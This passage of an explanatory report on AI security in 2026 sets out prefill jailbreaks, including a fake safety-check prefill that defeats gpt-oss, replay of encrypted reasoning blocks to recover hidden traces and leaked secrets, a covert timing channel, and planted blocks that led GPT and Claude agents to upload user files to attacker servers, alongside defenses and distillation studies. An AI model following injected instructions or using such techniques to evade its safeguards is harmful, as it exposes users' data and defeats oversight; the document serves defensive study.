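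Both studies used AI models to grade the answers. Struppek and colleagues checked some of the grades by hand and found a few errors, but did not verify whether the harmful instructions were correct. They also asked fairly general questions. Their success rates are good evidence that prefill overcomes refusals, but weaker evidence about how much it would help someone with a difficult technical problem.

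### Prefill inside the reasoning trace

Struppek and colleagues also prefilled the reasoning traces of the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking. In the successful attacks, the models typically put nearly all of the harmful material in the trace, often as steps or working code, and then often refused in the answer. The researchers still counted these cases as successes because the harmful material was typically so well organized. A test that examined only the answers of models like these would miss much of the harmful material.

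gpt-oss behaved differently. When the researchers prefilled the trace of the larger version, only 25% of requests succeeded, even with every kind of prefill available. The model usually noted in its trace that the request was not allowed, and then refused. But when they left the trace empty and prefilled the answer instead, at least 99% succeeded on both versions of gpt-oss. The model's reasoning had been protecting it, and an attacker with the weights can skip the reasoning.

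Almost every kind of prefill made gpt-oss less capable, which might have limited the danger. On a mathematics test where the model normally scored 96.2%, these prefills lowered its accuracy by 10 to 54 percentage points. The researchers then wrote a prefill that imitated the model's own safety check but reached the wrong conclusion. It succeeded on 92.2% of the harmful requests and reduced the mathematics score by only 4.8 points. The harmful answers it produced were also longer, averaging 2,912 tokens compared with 1,754 for the general-purpose prefills.

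A similar imitation raised the success rate on Qwen3-Next Thinking to 54.8%, from 32.4% for the best general-purpose prefill. Ending the trace soon afterwards raised it to 83.8%. Kuo and colleagues' attack on o1 also used imitation reasoning, but they had to place it in the user's message, while an attacker who controls the trace can put it where the model's own reasoning belongs. Training a model to check requests in its trace therefore protects well against ordinary users, but less well against someone who can write the result of the check.

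### Where refusal fails inside the model

In July 2026, Kwon, an independent researcher, studied this failure in four small open-weight models. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at the end of the user's message. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short prefill reduced refusals from 100% to 3%. Yet the requests the model now complied with had an average harmfulness score of 0.975 out of 1, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

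Kwon points out that part of this result is inevitable. The model processes the request before the prefill, so the prefill can't change the reading at that point. But the high score rules out the simplest explanation for why the attack works, that the model doesn't recognize the requests as harmful.

To find where the decision goes wrong, Kwon strengthened the harmfulness signal in different parts of a window covering the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Strengthening it in the first half of the window restored refusals in 42% of cases, about as many as strengthening it throughout. Strengthening it only in the second half restored 6%, even at double strength, and changing only the opening token restored 9%. This supports Qi and colleagues' finding that the opening matters most, although changing one token is not enough. In the main comparison, strengthening the signal restored 48% of refusals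 and random changes of the same size restored 14%, so some of the effect comes from merely disturbing the model.

Kwon also blocked the model's access to the prefill while it wrote the first part of its continuation. In a model with no safety training, this reduced the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking a similar amount of access to other text left it at 64%. Prefill thus seems to work mainly through a language model's ordinary tendency to continue the text it is given, rather than by switching off a safety mechanism. Most of these experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, very small by current standards. The attack also worked on larger models, and cut refusals from 100% to 15% in one with 14 billion.

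In November 2026, Yang, Zhao and Li (*J-Anchor*) used a technique that translates a model's internal activity into the words it favors. They tracked two signals token by token, one from words of refusal, such as "sorry", and one from words for harm, such as "illegal". Both signals weakened as the prefill grew longer. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had dropped to the level seen with a harmless request, but the harmfulness signal was still above that level.

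Their defense, J-Anchor, records both signals just before the model's turn begins, when the attacker has not yet written anything there. If they are high enough to suggest a harmful request, it sets a target for the refusal signal and makes up any shortfall while the model reads the prefill. In simplified form,

target = ρ × max(initial refusal signal, initial harmfulness signal)

correction = max(0, target − current refusal signal)

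Here ρ sets the strength of the defense. If ρ is 3, the initial refusal signal is 1.5 and the initial harmfulness signal is 2, the target is 6. If the refusal signal has fallen to 0.5 after a few prefilled tokens, J-Anchor adds 5.5 to reach the target. It keeps checking the refusal signal as the model writes and intervenes again if the signal falls below its starting level.

Yang and colleagues tested a short prefill and a 500-token prefill on several sets of harmful requests. These are the results for the largest set, which had 313 requests.

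| Model | Short prefill | Short prefill, J-Anchor | 500-token prefill | 500-token prefill, J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% | 1.0% | 90.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.3% | 0.3% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.7% | 3.8% | 90.7% | 11.5% |

Longer prefills were more successful against the undefended models, as one would expect if h falls as a reply goes on. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that h is 5% for each of the first 20 tokens and zero afterwards. A model that has just begun to comply would then finish its answer 36% of the time, whatever the answer's length. A prefill covering all 20 tokens would raise this to 100%.

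J-Anchor made the models refuse slightly more harmless requests. On one test of requests that only sound dangerous, the refusal rate stayed at 7.6% for Llama and rose from 12% to 16% for Gemma. A rival defense stopped nearly as many attacks on Gemma but made it refuse 60.4% of those harmless requests. Random changes to Gemma's internal activity worked almost as well as J-Anchor against the attacks, so the other models provide better evidence for the proposed explanation. Yang and colleagues turned reasoning off in the Qwen models, so their results are weak evidence about attacks that prefill a trace.

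J-Anchor needs no retraining, but it has to run alongside the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model could use J-Anchor and continue to offer prefill, but an attacker who runs the model privately would leave it out.

### What developers and safety testers lost

For fixed formats, Claude's structured outputs feature works better than prefill. The developer specifies the fields and the type of value each may contain, and the feature constrains the whole reply to that pattern. Prefilling a brace guaranteed only the first character. In the smart-home example, structured outputs could also ensure that the reply includes a price.

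Other uses have weaker replacements. Anthropic suggests that developers ask the model to skip its introduction, and use their own software to remove any that still appears. To resume an interrupted reply, they can quote its last words in a new user message and ask for the rest. Reminders for long conversations can also go into the user's message. A model can misunderstand or ignore these instructions, whereas a prefilled opening was certain to appear. Replacing prefill can also use more output tokens, as in Anthropic's multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant".

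Opus 5.5 also no longer lets developers force the model to call a tool, so they must ask it to in the prompt. Anthropic had suggested tool calls as a way to sort text into categories, using a tool that accepts only the permitted labels. Structured outputs still cover this use, but developers now depend more on features that Anthropic has designed for particular purposes than they did with prefill, which let them improvise.

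Safety testers used prefill to start a model's answer with, for example, a false claim or a harmful plan, then checked whether the model corrected itself. An ordinary test shows only whether the model refuses at the start. By varying the length of the prefill, testers could also learn how far into a bad answer the model could still correct itself.

Anthropic still uses prefilling in its own automated audits, where another AI model investigates Claude in about 2,400 simulated situations and can prefill partial replies from Opus 4.6. Anthropic says this has a "modest" benefit in getting Claude to describe itself and reveal related information. It tells the model that scores the audits not to treat responses to such prefills as opportunities for real misuse, because customers can't prefill replies from this model.

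That instruction makes sense for estimating the risk from current customers, but it leaves a gap in the public evidence. Anthropic measured Opus 4.6's susceptibility only to complete false replies earlier in the conversation. It did not publish how often the model changes course after a partial false reply, and outsiders can no longer test this. They can test open-weight models, but gpt-oss and Qwen3 responded so differently to prefilled reasoning that results from one model are weak evidence about another. Outsiders did not lose the ability to prefill Claude's reasoning trace in 2026, because Anthropic had never allowed it.

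### What removal achieves while open models remain editable

Removing prefill from Claude does not protect open-weight models, so it does not stop an attacker who is satisfied with one. People who have the weights can prefill a model, retrain it or delete the part of its internal activity that leads to refusal. When Struppek and colleagues tested models with that activity deleted, the models gave harmful answers to between 78.2% and 98.3% of requests without any prefill.

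Removing prefill hinders attackers who want help that open-weight models can't yet give. Struppek and colleagues note that these models are still less capable than the best closed ones. The safety benefit is greatest where that gap is large, and would shrink if open-weight models caught up. Anthropic's older models still accept prefill, but they are less capable than its newest ones, and attackers will lose access when the company retires them.

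Anthropic has blocked only the more powerful form of the attack. A developer can still send a false conversation history in which Claude appears to have helped with a harmful request, then ask it to continue. Opus 4.6 is "still vulnerable" to this, according to the system card, though slightly less than Opus 4.5. But Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefilling than Sonnet 4.6. Replaying encrypted reasoning blocks in a new conversation can have a similar effect.

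False histories are hard to ban because the API is stateless, so developers have to send back Claude's earlier replies. Anthropic could sign every reply and reject any that a developer changed, but this would also stop developers from correcting a mistake in an old reply or continuing a conversation that began with another company's model.

A provider could also keep prefill and screen requests more carefully. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis doubt that ordinary filters would help much, because prefill acts on the model's output, and they recommend that closed providers clean or block text that customers place in the model's turn. Kwon's results suggest that filters that read the user's message may help more, because prefill doesn't change the wording of the request. Such a filter still has to recognize the request as harmful, though, and Kwon's probe gave an average score of only 0.49 to unsafe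 requests whose phrasing differed from its training examples.

A total ban is simpler and doesn't depend on a filter's accuracy. That is probably a reasonable tradeoff for ordinary customers, who can use structured outputs. These advantages are a weaker reason to refuse prefill to vetted safety testers, whose work requires it. The ban also doesn't make Claude any better at abandoning a harmful answer once it has started. Someone who stole the weights of Opus 4.6 could prefill both its answers and its reasoning, and it is hard to tell from the public evidence how well the model would resist.

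## Encrypted reasoning blocks and the flaw found in 2026

An encrypted reasoning block is part of a model's turn that developers store but can neither read nor change, whereas prefill let them write part of the turn themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return reasoning traces in this form. Until the summer of 2026, a block from one conversation also worked in others, and researchers used this flaw to recover hidden traces. Some of the traces contained passwords and personal data that users had published without knowing it.

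### Why providers hand out traces they want to hide

Panfilov and colleagues give three reasons for the design. Encryption keeps the trace confidential, so competitors can't collect it and users don't see harmful passages. It also protects the trace from tampering. Otherwise, a developer could write a false trace and return it as the model's own, much as attackers did when they prefilled the traces of open-weight models. Finally, the developer stores the block, so the provider doesn't have to.

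Storage matters most for customers who don't let the provider keep their data, an arrangement that OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls zero data retention. OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* presents encrypted blocks as the solution for these customers. It also says that models such as o3 and o4-mini perform better and use fewer tokens when they can reuse their reasoning between tool calls. Developers without this arrangement can also use the blocks if they turn off storage, according to *WebSocket events*, a page of OpenAI's API reference.

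Blocks that work everywhere are also convenient for developers, who sometimes switch to a cheaper model mid-conversation, split a conversation into two branches, or replace its early part with a summary. Anthropic documents that blocks made on one cloud platform work on others, with exceptions for some recent models. So at least some of the portability that later caused trouble was intentional.

### What authenticated encryption checks

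Authenticated encryption hides a message and also detects any change to it. The provider holds a secret key K. To make a block, it combines the key with the trace M, a number N that it uses only once (a nonce), and some associated data A:

(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, M, A)

C is the ciphertext, and T is a short tag that depends on all four inputs. When the block comes back, the provider supplies the associated data again, here called A′:

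Decrypt(K, N, C, T, A′) = M if A′ = A and nobody has changed N, C or T; otherwise an error

The associated data isn't secret. It can be facts the provider knows from each new request, such as the sender's account, so it doesn't have to be sent with the block. If those facts have changed since the provider made the block, the tag won't match and the provider will reject the block.

Suppose the cooking app's account is called Cook, and its first conversation with a large model produces a block. One provider uses "reasoning block, version 1" as the associated data, and another uses "account Cook, conversation 1, large model". Somebody then includes the block in four different requests.

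| Request | "Reasoning block, version 1" | "Account Cook, conversation 1, large model" |
|---|---|---|
| Cook, conversation 1, large model | Accepted | Accepted |
| Cook, conversation 2, large model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Cook, conversation 1, small model | Accepted | Rejected |
| A stranger's account | Accepted | Rejected |

The first provider accepts the block in any request because it uses the same associated data for every request. Its check confirms that one of its own models wrote the trace, but not who the model wrote it for or what it was responding to.

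None of the three companies had published the details of its encryption by July 2026. Panfilov and colleagues concluded from the blocks' behavior that the encryption authenticated a block's content but not its context. A block's header may include the name of the model that produced it, but this helps only if the provider compares that name with the model in the new request.

### Green's tests in May 2026

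Matthew Green's blog post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 29, 2026) describes a weekend of experiments on reasoning blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic. Green, a cryptographer, was setting up an AI agent when an error message mentioned a signature on Claude's reasoning, and he wondered why anyone would protect the reasoning that way.

When Green changed any of the encrypted data, the API returned an error. But it accepted unchanged blocks in the wrong order, in other sessions and in other accounts. OpenAI's blocks also worked with other models, while the Claude models "got fussy" about this. Green inferred that each company probably used one global key for all its customers. A separate key for each account would have prevented replay between accounts, regardless of the associated data.

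A shared key has other disadvantages. Customers who pay attention to data retention may not expect their traces to depend on the same rarely changed key as everyone else's. Green also thought that the 12-byte nonces in Anthropic's blocks were "probably a bit too short". A nonce of that length has 2⁹⁶ possible values. If a provider picks them at random for n blocks under one key, the chance that at least one repeats is roughly

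n² / 2⁹⁷

The chance of a repeated nonce is about 6 in a million for a trillion blocks and about 6% for 100 trillion. With the ciphers Green suspected, a repeated nonce can reveal information about both messages. Green doesn't report finding a repeat, and separate keys would make one much less likely.

A model doesn't necessarily use a replayed block just because the API accepts it. In most of Green's trials, the replayed block had no visible effect. In one exception, GPT-5.5 had reasoned about a social security number in the first session. When Green replayed the block in a new session on another account, the model produced the same number, even though nothing in the new conversation mentioned it. But if Green had told the model in the first session to keep something from the user, it usually withheld it in the new session too. Green suspected that someone could extract the hidden text,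 but he couldn't do it himself.

Green had more success with the length of the reasoning. A longer trace makes a longer block, uses more tokens and takes more time. In one experiment, an application's instructions contained a secret byte (eight bits) and told the model never to reveal it. He got the model to reason at length about a bit if it was 1 and briefly if it was 0, with the same visible answer either way. Across 80 trials, ten for each bit, the length of the reasoning revealed the bits. So did the response time, which a user of an ordinary chat app can measure without seeing a block.

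This kind of leak is slow. At ten requests per bit, extracting a 20-character password stored at eight bits per character would take 1,600 requests. The leak is also hard to prevent because it doesn't depend on the encryption. A provider could pad every block to the same size, but the token count and the delay would still vary. Green suggests that models might have to apply their disclosure rules before they reason about a secret, but points out that applying a rule often requires reasoning.

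Green reported both problems through the companies' bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. By Green's account, OpenAI said it could not reproduce his report, and he sent his scripts too late. Anthropic saw no security implications in either problem but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green called this a "fine decision" but advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts as a precaution.

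Anthropic's response was understandable because Green had been able to extract so little. But Green had also shown that text from one account could reach another, and tying a block to an account is easy because the provider already knows which account sent each request. By early July, other researchers had a working attack.

### How well researchers recovered hidden traces

Panfilov and colleagues extended Green's work to Google and found that, at all three companies, they could make a weaker model reveal a stronger model's trace. Training the stronger model not to disclose its reasoning didn't help, because the weaker model disclosed it. Monitoring the stronger model for suspicious requests could also miss the attack, particularly if someone other than the attacker had produced the block and published it.

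The flaw was widest at Google, where each Gemini model tested could read blocks from all the others. Claude models could also read each other's blocks, except those from Claude Fable 5, which only Fable 5 could read. OpenAI's newest models could read each other's blocks and those from older models, but the older models couldn't read blocks from the newest ones. The rules that protected Fable 5 and the newest GPT models show that providers could already restrict blocks by model.

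To test how much of a trace they recovered, the researchers gave 17 models 120 programming problems each, taken from the competition site Codeforces. For every trace they compared two token counts:

recovery ratio = tokens in the recovered trace / reasoning tokens the API reported

Recovering 1,900 tokens of the 2,000-token cooking trace would give a ratio of 0.95. The median ratio was 1.00 for each of the three providers, and Panfilov and colleagues report that 82% to 89% of traces came within 5% of the original length. Some of the failures were traces longer than the 12,000 tokens they allowed for each recovery.

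The API's count is a good benchmark because companies bill by it. A model that summarized or invented a trace would be unlikely to match the count so closely on hundreds of problems. A trace that matches the count could still have individual words or numbers wrong.

The attack was also cheap. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that recovering 10,000 long traces would cost about $720 at the weaker model's normal prices. They spent about $30,000 on API use for the entire project.

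Nobody broke the encryption itself, either by finding a key or by decrypting a block without the provider's help. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* makes the same distinction about a real campaign to extract its models' reasoning. The company traced that campaign back to the first week of July.

### Secrets that users could not remove

The flaw also exposed users of AI agents. Developers often publish complete agent sessions to share a dataset or let others reproduce a result, and the files usually include the encrypted blocks. Anyone with an account at the same provider could have recovered the reasoning traces in those blocks.

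To see what people had revealed, Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites where developers share code, models and data. The sessions contained 315,320 reasoning blocks from Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The researchers recovered the traces and had an AI model search them for private information. It flagged 1,028 blocks (0.3%). Because sessions averaged 47 blocks each, a larger share of sessions, 328 (4.9%), contained at least one real leak.

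The scan found 367 pieces of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and keys for other services. Some came from benchmarks, which are standardized tests. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went through the passport and card details of an invented customer, Alex Green, while booking a flight. The finds from real users' sessions are more worrying and include 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys, 30 personal email addresses and 36 postal addresses.

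A broader count gives 704 private items for real users' sessions. Only 64 of these, or 9%, appear nowhere in the readable part of the session. The other 640 were already in plain text, so encryption had little to do with those leaks. The 64 are the best evidence for a new kind of risk. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that either the user had removed the information from the readable text before publishing, or the model had brought it in from its memory of earlier conversations. A third possibility is that the weaker model invented some of them during recovery. Green found in his own tests that models readily make up secret instructions they don't have, and the search for private data also relied on a model's judgment.

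Attempts to remove sensitive data were one common cause of leaks. When a user asks an agent to clean up a session or a set of files, the model looks for sensitive values and lists them in its trace in order to remove them. In one published session, GPT-5.2 Codex listed the API keys it had to delete before the user put a project on GitHub. The user could check that the keys were gone from the files, but could not see that the encrypted block now contained them. *Leaky Thoughts* found the same behavior in open-weight models, but their users can read and edit the trace.

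Anthropic acknowledges in *Preserved thinking*, a help page from later in 2026, that blocks can contain private information that isn't visible in a transcript. Since users can't remove individual secrets from a block, Panfilov and colleagues advise deleting every block before sharing a session. For sessions already shared, they recommend treating everything the model reasoned about as disclosed. Developers would then need to replace any password or key the agent could see, even if it never appeared in the conversation.

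Public sessions may understate the problem. People who publish a session presumably choose one that seems harmless, and many will have removed sensitive information from it first. Panfilov and colleagues expect leaks to be much more common in the sessions that companies keep private, though they didn't test any. An attacker would first have to obtain the files to extract anything from those sessions.

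### Instructions hidden in a shared session

Blocks from strangers can also harm the people who use them. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. A person or filter reading the same page can usually find the instructions, but only the model can read them if they are inside an encrypted block.

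An attacker can't write a block without the key. But a genuine block can contain reasoning in which the model has absorbed a malicious instruction, and until the fixes, such a block also worked in other users' sessions. The provider's tamper check makes this worse because it certifies the planted text as the model's own reasoning.

Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated this with a block from o4-mini that contained an instruction to send copies of PowerPoint files to an outside server. They added the block to a session with GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script to put a thank-you slide at the end of a presentation. Sol's script added the slide but also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server, even though nothing in the readable conversation mentioned a server.

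A second demonstration used a long session from PostTrainBench, a test in which agents carry out research on training AI models. A run takes a lot of computing, so a researcher might prefer to resume one that somebody else has published. Panfilov and colleagues planted a block near the end of such a session. When Claude Opus 4.7 continued the session, it kept a file of notes on its research methods and uploaded the file to the attacker's server after every change.

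Both demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but the researchers don't report how often it works. Someone who read Sol's script carefully would find the command that uploads the file, and a monitor that checks an agent's network connections could detect the transfer. But the monitor couldn't trace the transfer to the encrypted block, so the block might remain in the session and cause another.

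Green had described a related danger for companies that build chat apps. If an app carelessly passes a user's input to the API, a malicious user may be able to insert a block from elsewhere into the conversation. Developers can prevent this by letting users send only ordinary text.

### The fixes and what they protect

Panfilov and colleagues reported the flaw to the three providers, as well as to Microsoft and Hugging Face, before publishing the paper in August 2026. They counted the secrets they had recovered, then deleted them. All the providers acknowledged the report, and the attacks then stopped working. In an August 11 update, Green credited the researchers with turning his idea into "a real working attack".

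The providers mainly fixed the flaw by checking blocks more strictly. For example, a provider can bind a block, or tie it to the conversation and the model that produced it. Anthropic has since bound blocks from some of its newest models to an account as well. The fixes did not end the leaks. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) reports that the security company Xint found another way to obtain OpenAI's traces in August, and that OpenAI closed it on October 23.

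Each form of binding protects against different attacks and interferes with different legitimate uses.

| A block works only with | Prevents | Does not prevent | Makes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account that produced it | Strangers reading published blocks, or planting their own in someone's session | Customers recovering traces from their own requests | Continuing a session that someone else shared |
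| The conversation that produced it | Use of a single captured block elsewhere | Replay of the whole conversation in order | Shortening or branching a conversation |
| The model that produced it | A weaker model revealing a stronger model's trace | Attempts to make the original model reveal it | Switching models without losing the reasoning |

Binding a block to an account protects users the most, because both dangers to them involve a stranger's account. It does little to protect a provider from competitors, who can produce blocks with their own accounts. Binding a block to the model and conversation protects the provider more directly, but is more disruptive because ordinary software often edits old messages.

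Panfilov and colleagues propose a way to bind a block to its conversation without including the entire text. They use a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if its input changes at all. The associated data for the next block would contain

aₙ₊₁ = H(account ‖ conversation ‖ H(traceₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

Here H is the hash, ‖ joins items together, and the salts are extra values mixed into the input. If someone moves the third block to a conversation with a different second block, the fingerprints won't match and the provider will reject the block. But an attacker who has all the blocks of a conversation can still replay them in order. The researchers accept this because collecting a whole session is harder than copying one block.

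This kind of chain breaks when a developer's software removes old messages to save space. If the second block is gone, the provider can't confirm that it came before the third. The researchers suggest arranging the fingerprints in a tree, so the provider can keep only the top one and still check the remaining blocks. The provider would then have to store a small amount of data for each session, which the encrypted design was meant to avoid.

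They also suggest that a provider should never accept the same block twice. This seems hard to combine with a stateless API, where a developer normally resends every earlier block with each request. The provider would also need a record of every block it had seen.

New bindings can't protect sessions that are already public, because the blocks in those sessions contain no information about the account or conversation. For these sessions, Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers retire the old keys and refuse any block made with them. That would make published traces permanently unreadable, but customers would also be unable to resume their own old sessions with the reasoning intact. A provider could reduce this problem by accepting old blocks for a fixed period and issuing new ones to customers who prove that the session is theirs.

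Storing traces on the provider's servers, which OpenAI and Google already offer as an option, would avoid many of these problems. A published session would then contain a random identifier instead of the encrypted trace. The provider would have to pay for storage and run a more complicated API. It would still need to check who sends an identifier, because an identifier that worked from any account would have the same flaw as an encrypted block that worked from any account. Customers with zero data retention couldn't use this option.

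A provider could also discard the trace after each turn. Several companies offer this, and recent Qwen models have a setting for it. That would leave nothing to steal or hide, but the model couldn't use its earlier reasoning in later turns. Discarding is harder with agents, because one turn can include many tool calls and the trace has to be kept until the last one. Anthropic has instead moved toward keeping traces. Claude Haiku 4.5 and some other older models ignore traces from earlier turns, while most newer ones keep them. Ignoring an old trace doesn't protect it if the developer still has the block.

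### Why a block is only partly hidden

Even with perfect binding, the model has to read the decrypted trace to continue from it, and the same model writes text that the customer can see. The trace therefore stays secret only if the model doesn't repeat it, however strong the encryption is. Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" for this reason.

A model's refusal is a much weaker barrier than a cipher. Suppose a model reveals its trace in a fraction p of attempts, and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

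1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model refuses 99% of attempts, which would look like a good refusal rate in most tests, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. By comparison, 500 guesses at a modern encryption key have practically no chance of success.

Providers can lower p by training models to refuse such requests, and lower k by suspending accounts that keep trying. They can also search answers for text that matches the trace. Panfilov and colleagues recommend refusal training for all of a provider's models, including its cheapest and oldest, because one weak model can undo the protection of the rest. Even with these measures, a block is not a safe place for secrets, and Panfilov and colleagues advise users never to treat it as one. Green's experiments with length give another reason for caution, because the model revealed the secret without repeating any of it.

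### Whether providers should encrypt traces at all

Panfilov and colleagues' evidence for encryption is the trace about car theft, which contained harmful detail that Opus 4.8 left out of its answer. Their attack exposed that detail only because the protection had failed. If the provider had returned readable traces, anyone who received the trace could have read the detail without an attack.

Most of the researchers' evidence against encryption concerns harm to users. Someone with a readable trace could have found the API keys and deleted them, or noticed the instruction to upload presentations. Encryption took away that option without reliably keeping strangers out. The researchers argue that providers adopted encryption for their own benefit, to stop competitors from copying their models, and that users bore much of the risk.

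That is fair for the period before the fixes, when a stranger could read a block but its owner couldn't without the same trick. If account binding works, it removes most of that unfairness, because the public can't read a published block either. Users still can't find out what a block contains, and they have to trust that the binding will hold for as long as the file exists.

The researchers go further and say that, commercial motives aside, giving users the full trace appears better for safety, because millions of users could notice problems that a few safety researchers inside the companies might miss. But the researchers underrate the risks of showing traces, which include harmful passages in the traces and pressure on companies to train the traces to look good.

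Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider turning off encryption for older models, whose reasoning is presumably less valuable to competitors and less helpful to criminals. This more limited proposal is easier to defend. They also ask providers to tell users when a trace contains personal data. A provider could do this with an automatic scan that returns a warning but no part of the trace. A developer who saw the warning would know to delete the block before publishing the session, and the warning would reveal almost nothing to competitors.

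## Distillation campaigns and the limits placed on developers

Most of those seeking hidden reasoning traces in bulk are competitors training their own models. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese companies of collecting their models' output on a large scale. Both then restricted how developers can edit a conversation and began blocking requests that try to extract a model's reasoning.

### What a student learns from a trace

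In distillation, the student learns by predicting the teacher's text. Let q be a question, t the teacher's reasoning trace and y its answer. Training lowers the student's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts that text:

loss with answers only = −log P(y | q)

loss with traces = −log P(t | q) − log P(y | q, t)

A student model trained only on answers has to learn to produce each answer directly from the question. If it is also trained on reasoning traces, it learns to write each step from the steps before it, and the final answer is then easy to predict from those steps.

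Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, use a school problem that shows the difference. Given a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2), find the k for which ka + b is parallel to a − 3b. The answer is −1/3, which is no help with any other pair of vectors. The working is

(k − 3) / 10 = (2k + 2) / (−4)

and a student that learns to set up this equation can solve the next problem too. A trace may also include checks, such as whether a second value of k would work. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, calls traces "a prime target" because they reflect how a model reasons its way to its output.

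A student model may not need many reasoning traces. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight Qwen model on about 1,000 problems with reasoning traces from a Gemini model, and it outperformed o1-preview on competition mathematics. Qwen's earlier training had already covered a lot of mathematics, so the traces probably trained it to apply that mathematics in long, careful solutions. A provider that wants to prevent this kind of distillation has to keep even small leaks of reasoning traces rare.

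The best evidence on recent models comes from OpenAI, which published OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* on November 20, 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, the teacher was a model of GPT-6 Astra's class working on programming and defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI trained one copy of a student on the full traces and another on the summaries that customers see. Both copies then went through some light reinforcement learning. These are their scores on two cybersecurity tests, with the largest allowance for reasoning (about 520,000 tokens, by a weighted count):

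| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Students trained on full traces did best in every comparison in the table. But with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, 18.0% to 13.6%. The student trained on full traces may have learned to reason at a length that no longer fit within the limit.

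Reinforcement learning also mattered more than whether the student model was trained on summaries or full traces. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the score of the student trained on summaries by 29 points, to well above that of the student trained on full traces without reinforcement learning.

Anthropic ran a similar comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Models trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full traces scored 80.4%, while those trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许. The 8.6-point gap is a useful advantage in a competitive market, but a rival that trained only on summaries would still have a capable model.

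### Rebuilding a trace from the answer

Both companies' comparisons seem to assume that a rival trains directly on the summaries. Zhang and colleagues studied a rival who first expands the summaries into full-length reasoning. They trained an "inversion" model to write a plausible reasoning trace from a question, a summary and an answer, using output from an open model whose real traces are available. They then used it to write traces for output from GPT-5.4 mini, a closed OpenAI model, and trained student models on these invented traces. Collecting 10,000 of GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries cost $173.

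The main student was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The table shows its scores on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, and on JEEBench, which also covers physics and chemistry.

| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |
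| Traces rebuilt by an inversion model that learned from R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% |
| A small R1 model's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Traces rebuilt by an inversion model that learned from the small R1 model | 73.2% | 31.6% |

The rise from 68.4% to 76.0% on MATH500 overstates the gain, because training on answers alone had made the student worse. Compared with the untrained student, the gain is 4.8 points. Training on R1's traces, which anyone can get without using GPT-5.4 mini, gave a score only 3.8 points lower on MATH500 and the same score on JEEBench. R1 and GPT-5.4 mini are about equally good at these problems, so a rival who already had R1 would gain little by attacking OpenAI.

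The last two rows are better evidence that something useful came from GPT-5.4 mini. Training on the small R1 model's traces lowered the student's scores. An inversion model trained only on those traces, but given GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries, produced traces that raised the scores. The gains over the untrained student were still only 2.0 and 3.3 points, and there was no comparable success in programming. Zhang and colleagues expect the method to help most when the closed model is much stronger than any model the attacker has, which is also the case that most worries providers.

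To measure how much the real traces would have helped, the researchers attacked R1 as if its traces were hidden. A student trained on summaries and answers scored 24.0% on JEEBench, compared with 36.3% for traces rebuilt with the small model's help and 43.7% for the real ones. The rebuilt traces recovered about three-fifths of the score lost by hiding the real ones. When the researchers also withheld the summaries, the score with rebuilt traces fell to 29.7%, so summaries help an attacker.

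In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained student models on data that current APIs readily supply, then applied reinforcement learning, and matched the gains from attacks that extract the full hidden traces. They conclude that a defense probably fails if it reveals enough information to reconstruct an approximate trace.

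That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's result, in which a gap of eight to ten points remained after reinforcement learning. But OpenAI used only a little reinforcement learning, and a student that learns directly from summaries is easy to defend against, as the 19.8% in Zhang and colleagues' table suggests. However, an inversion model for mathematics may not help much with a cybersecurity task in which the teacher reasons across hundreds of tool calls. Hiding traces seems to make copying slower and more expensive, but nobody outside the companies has measured by how much for the strongest models.

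### The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI describe

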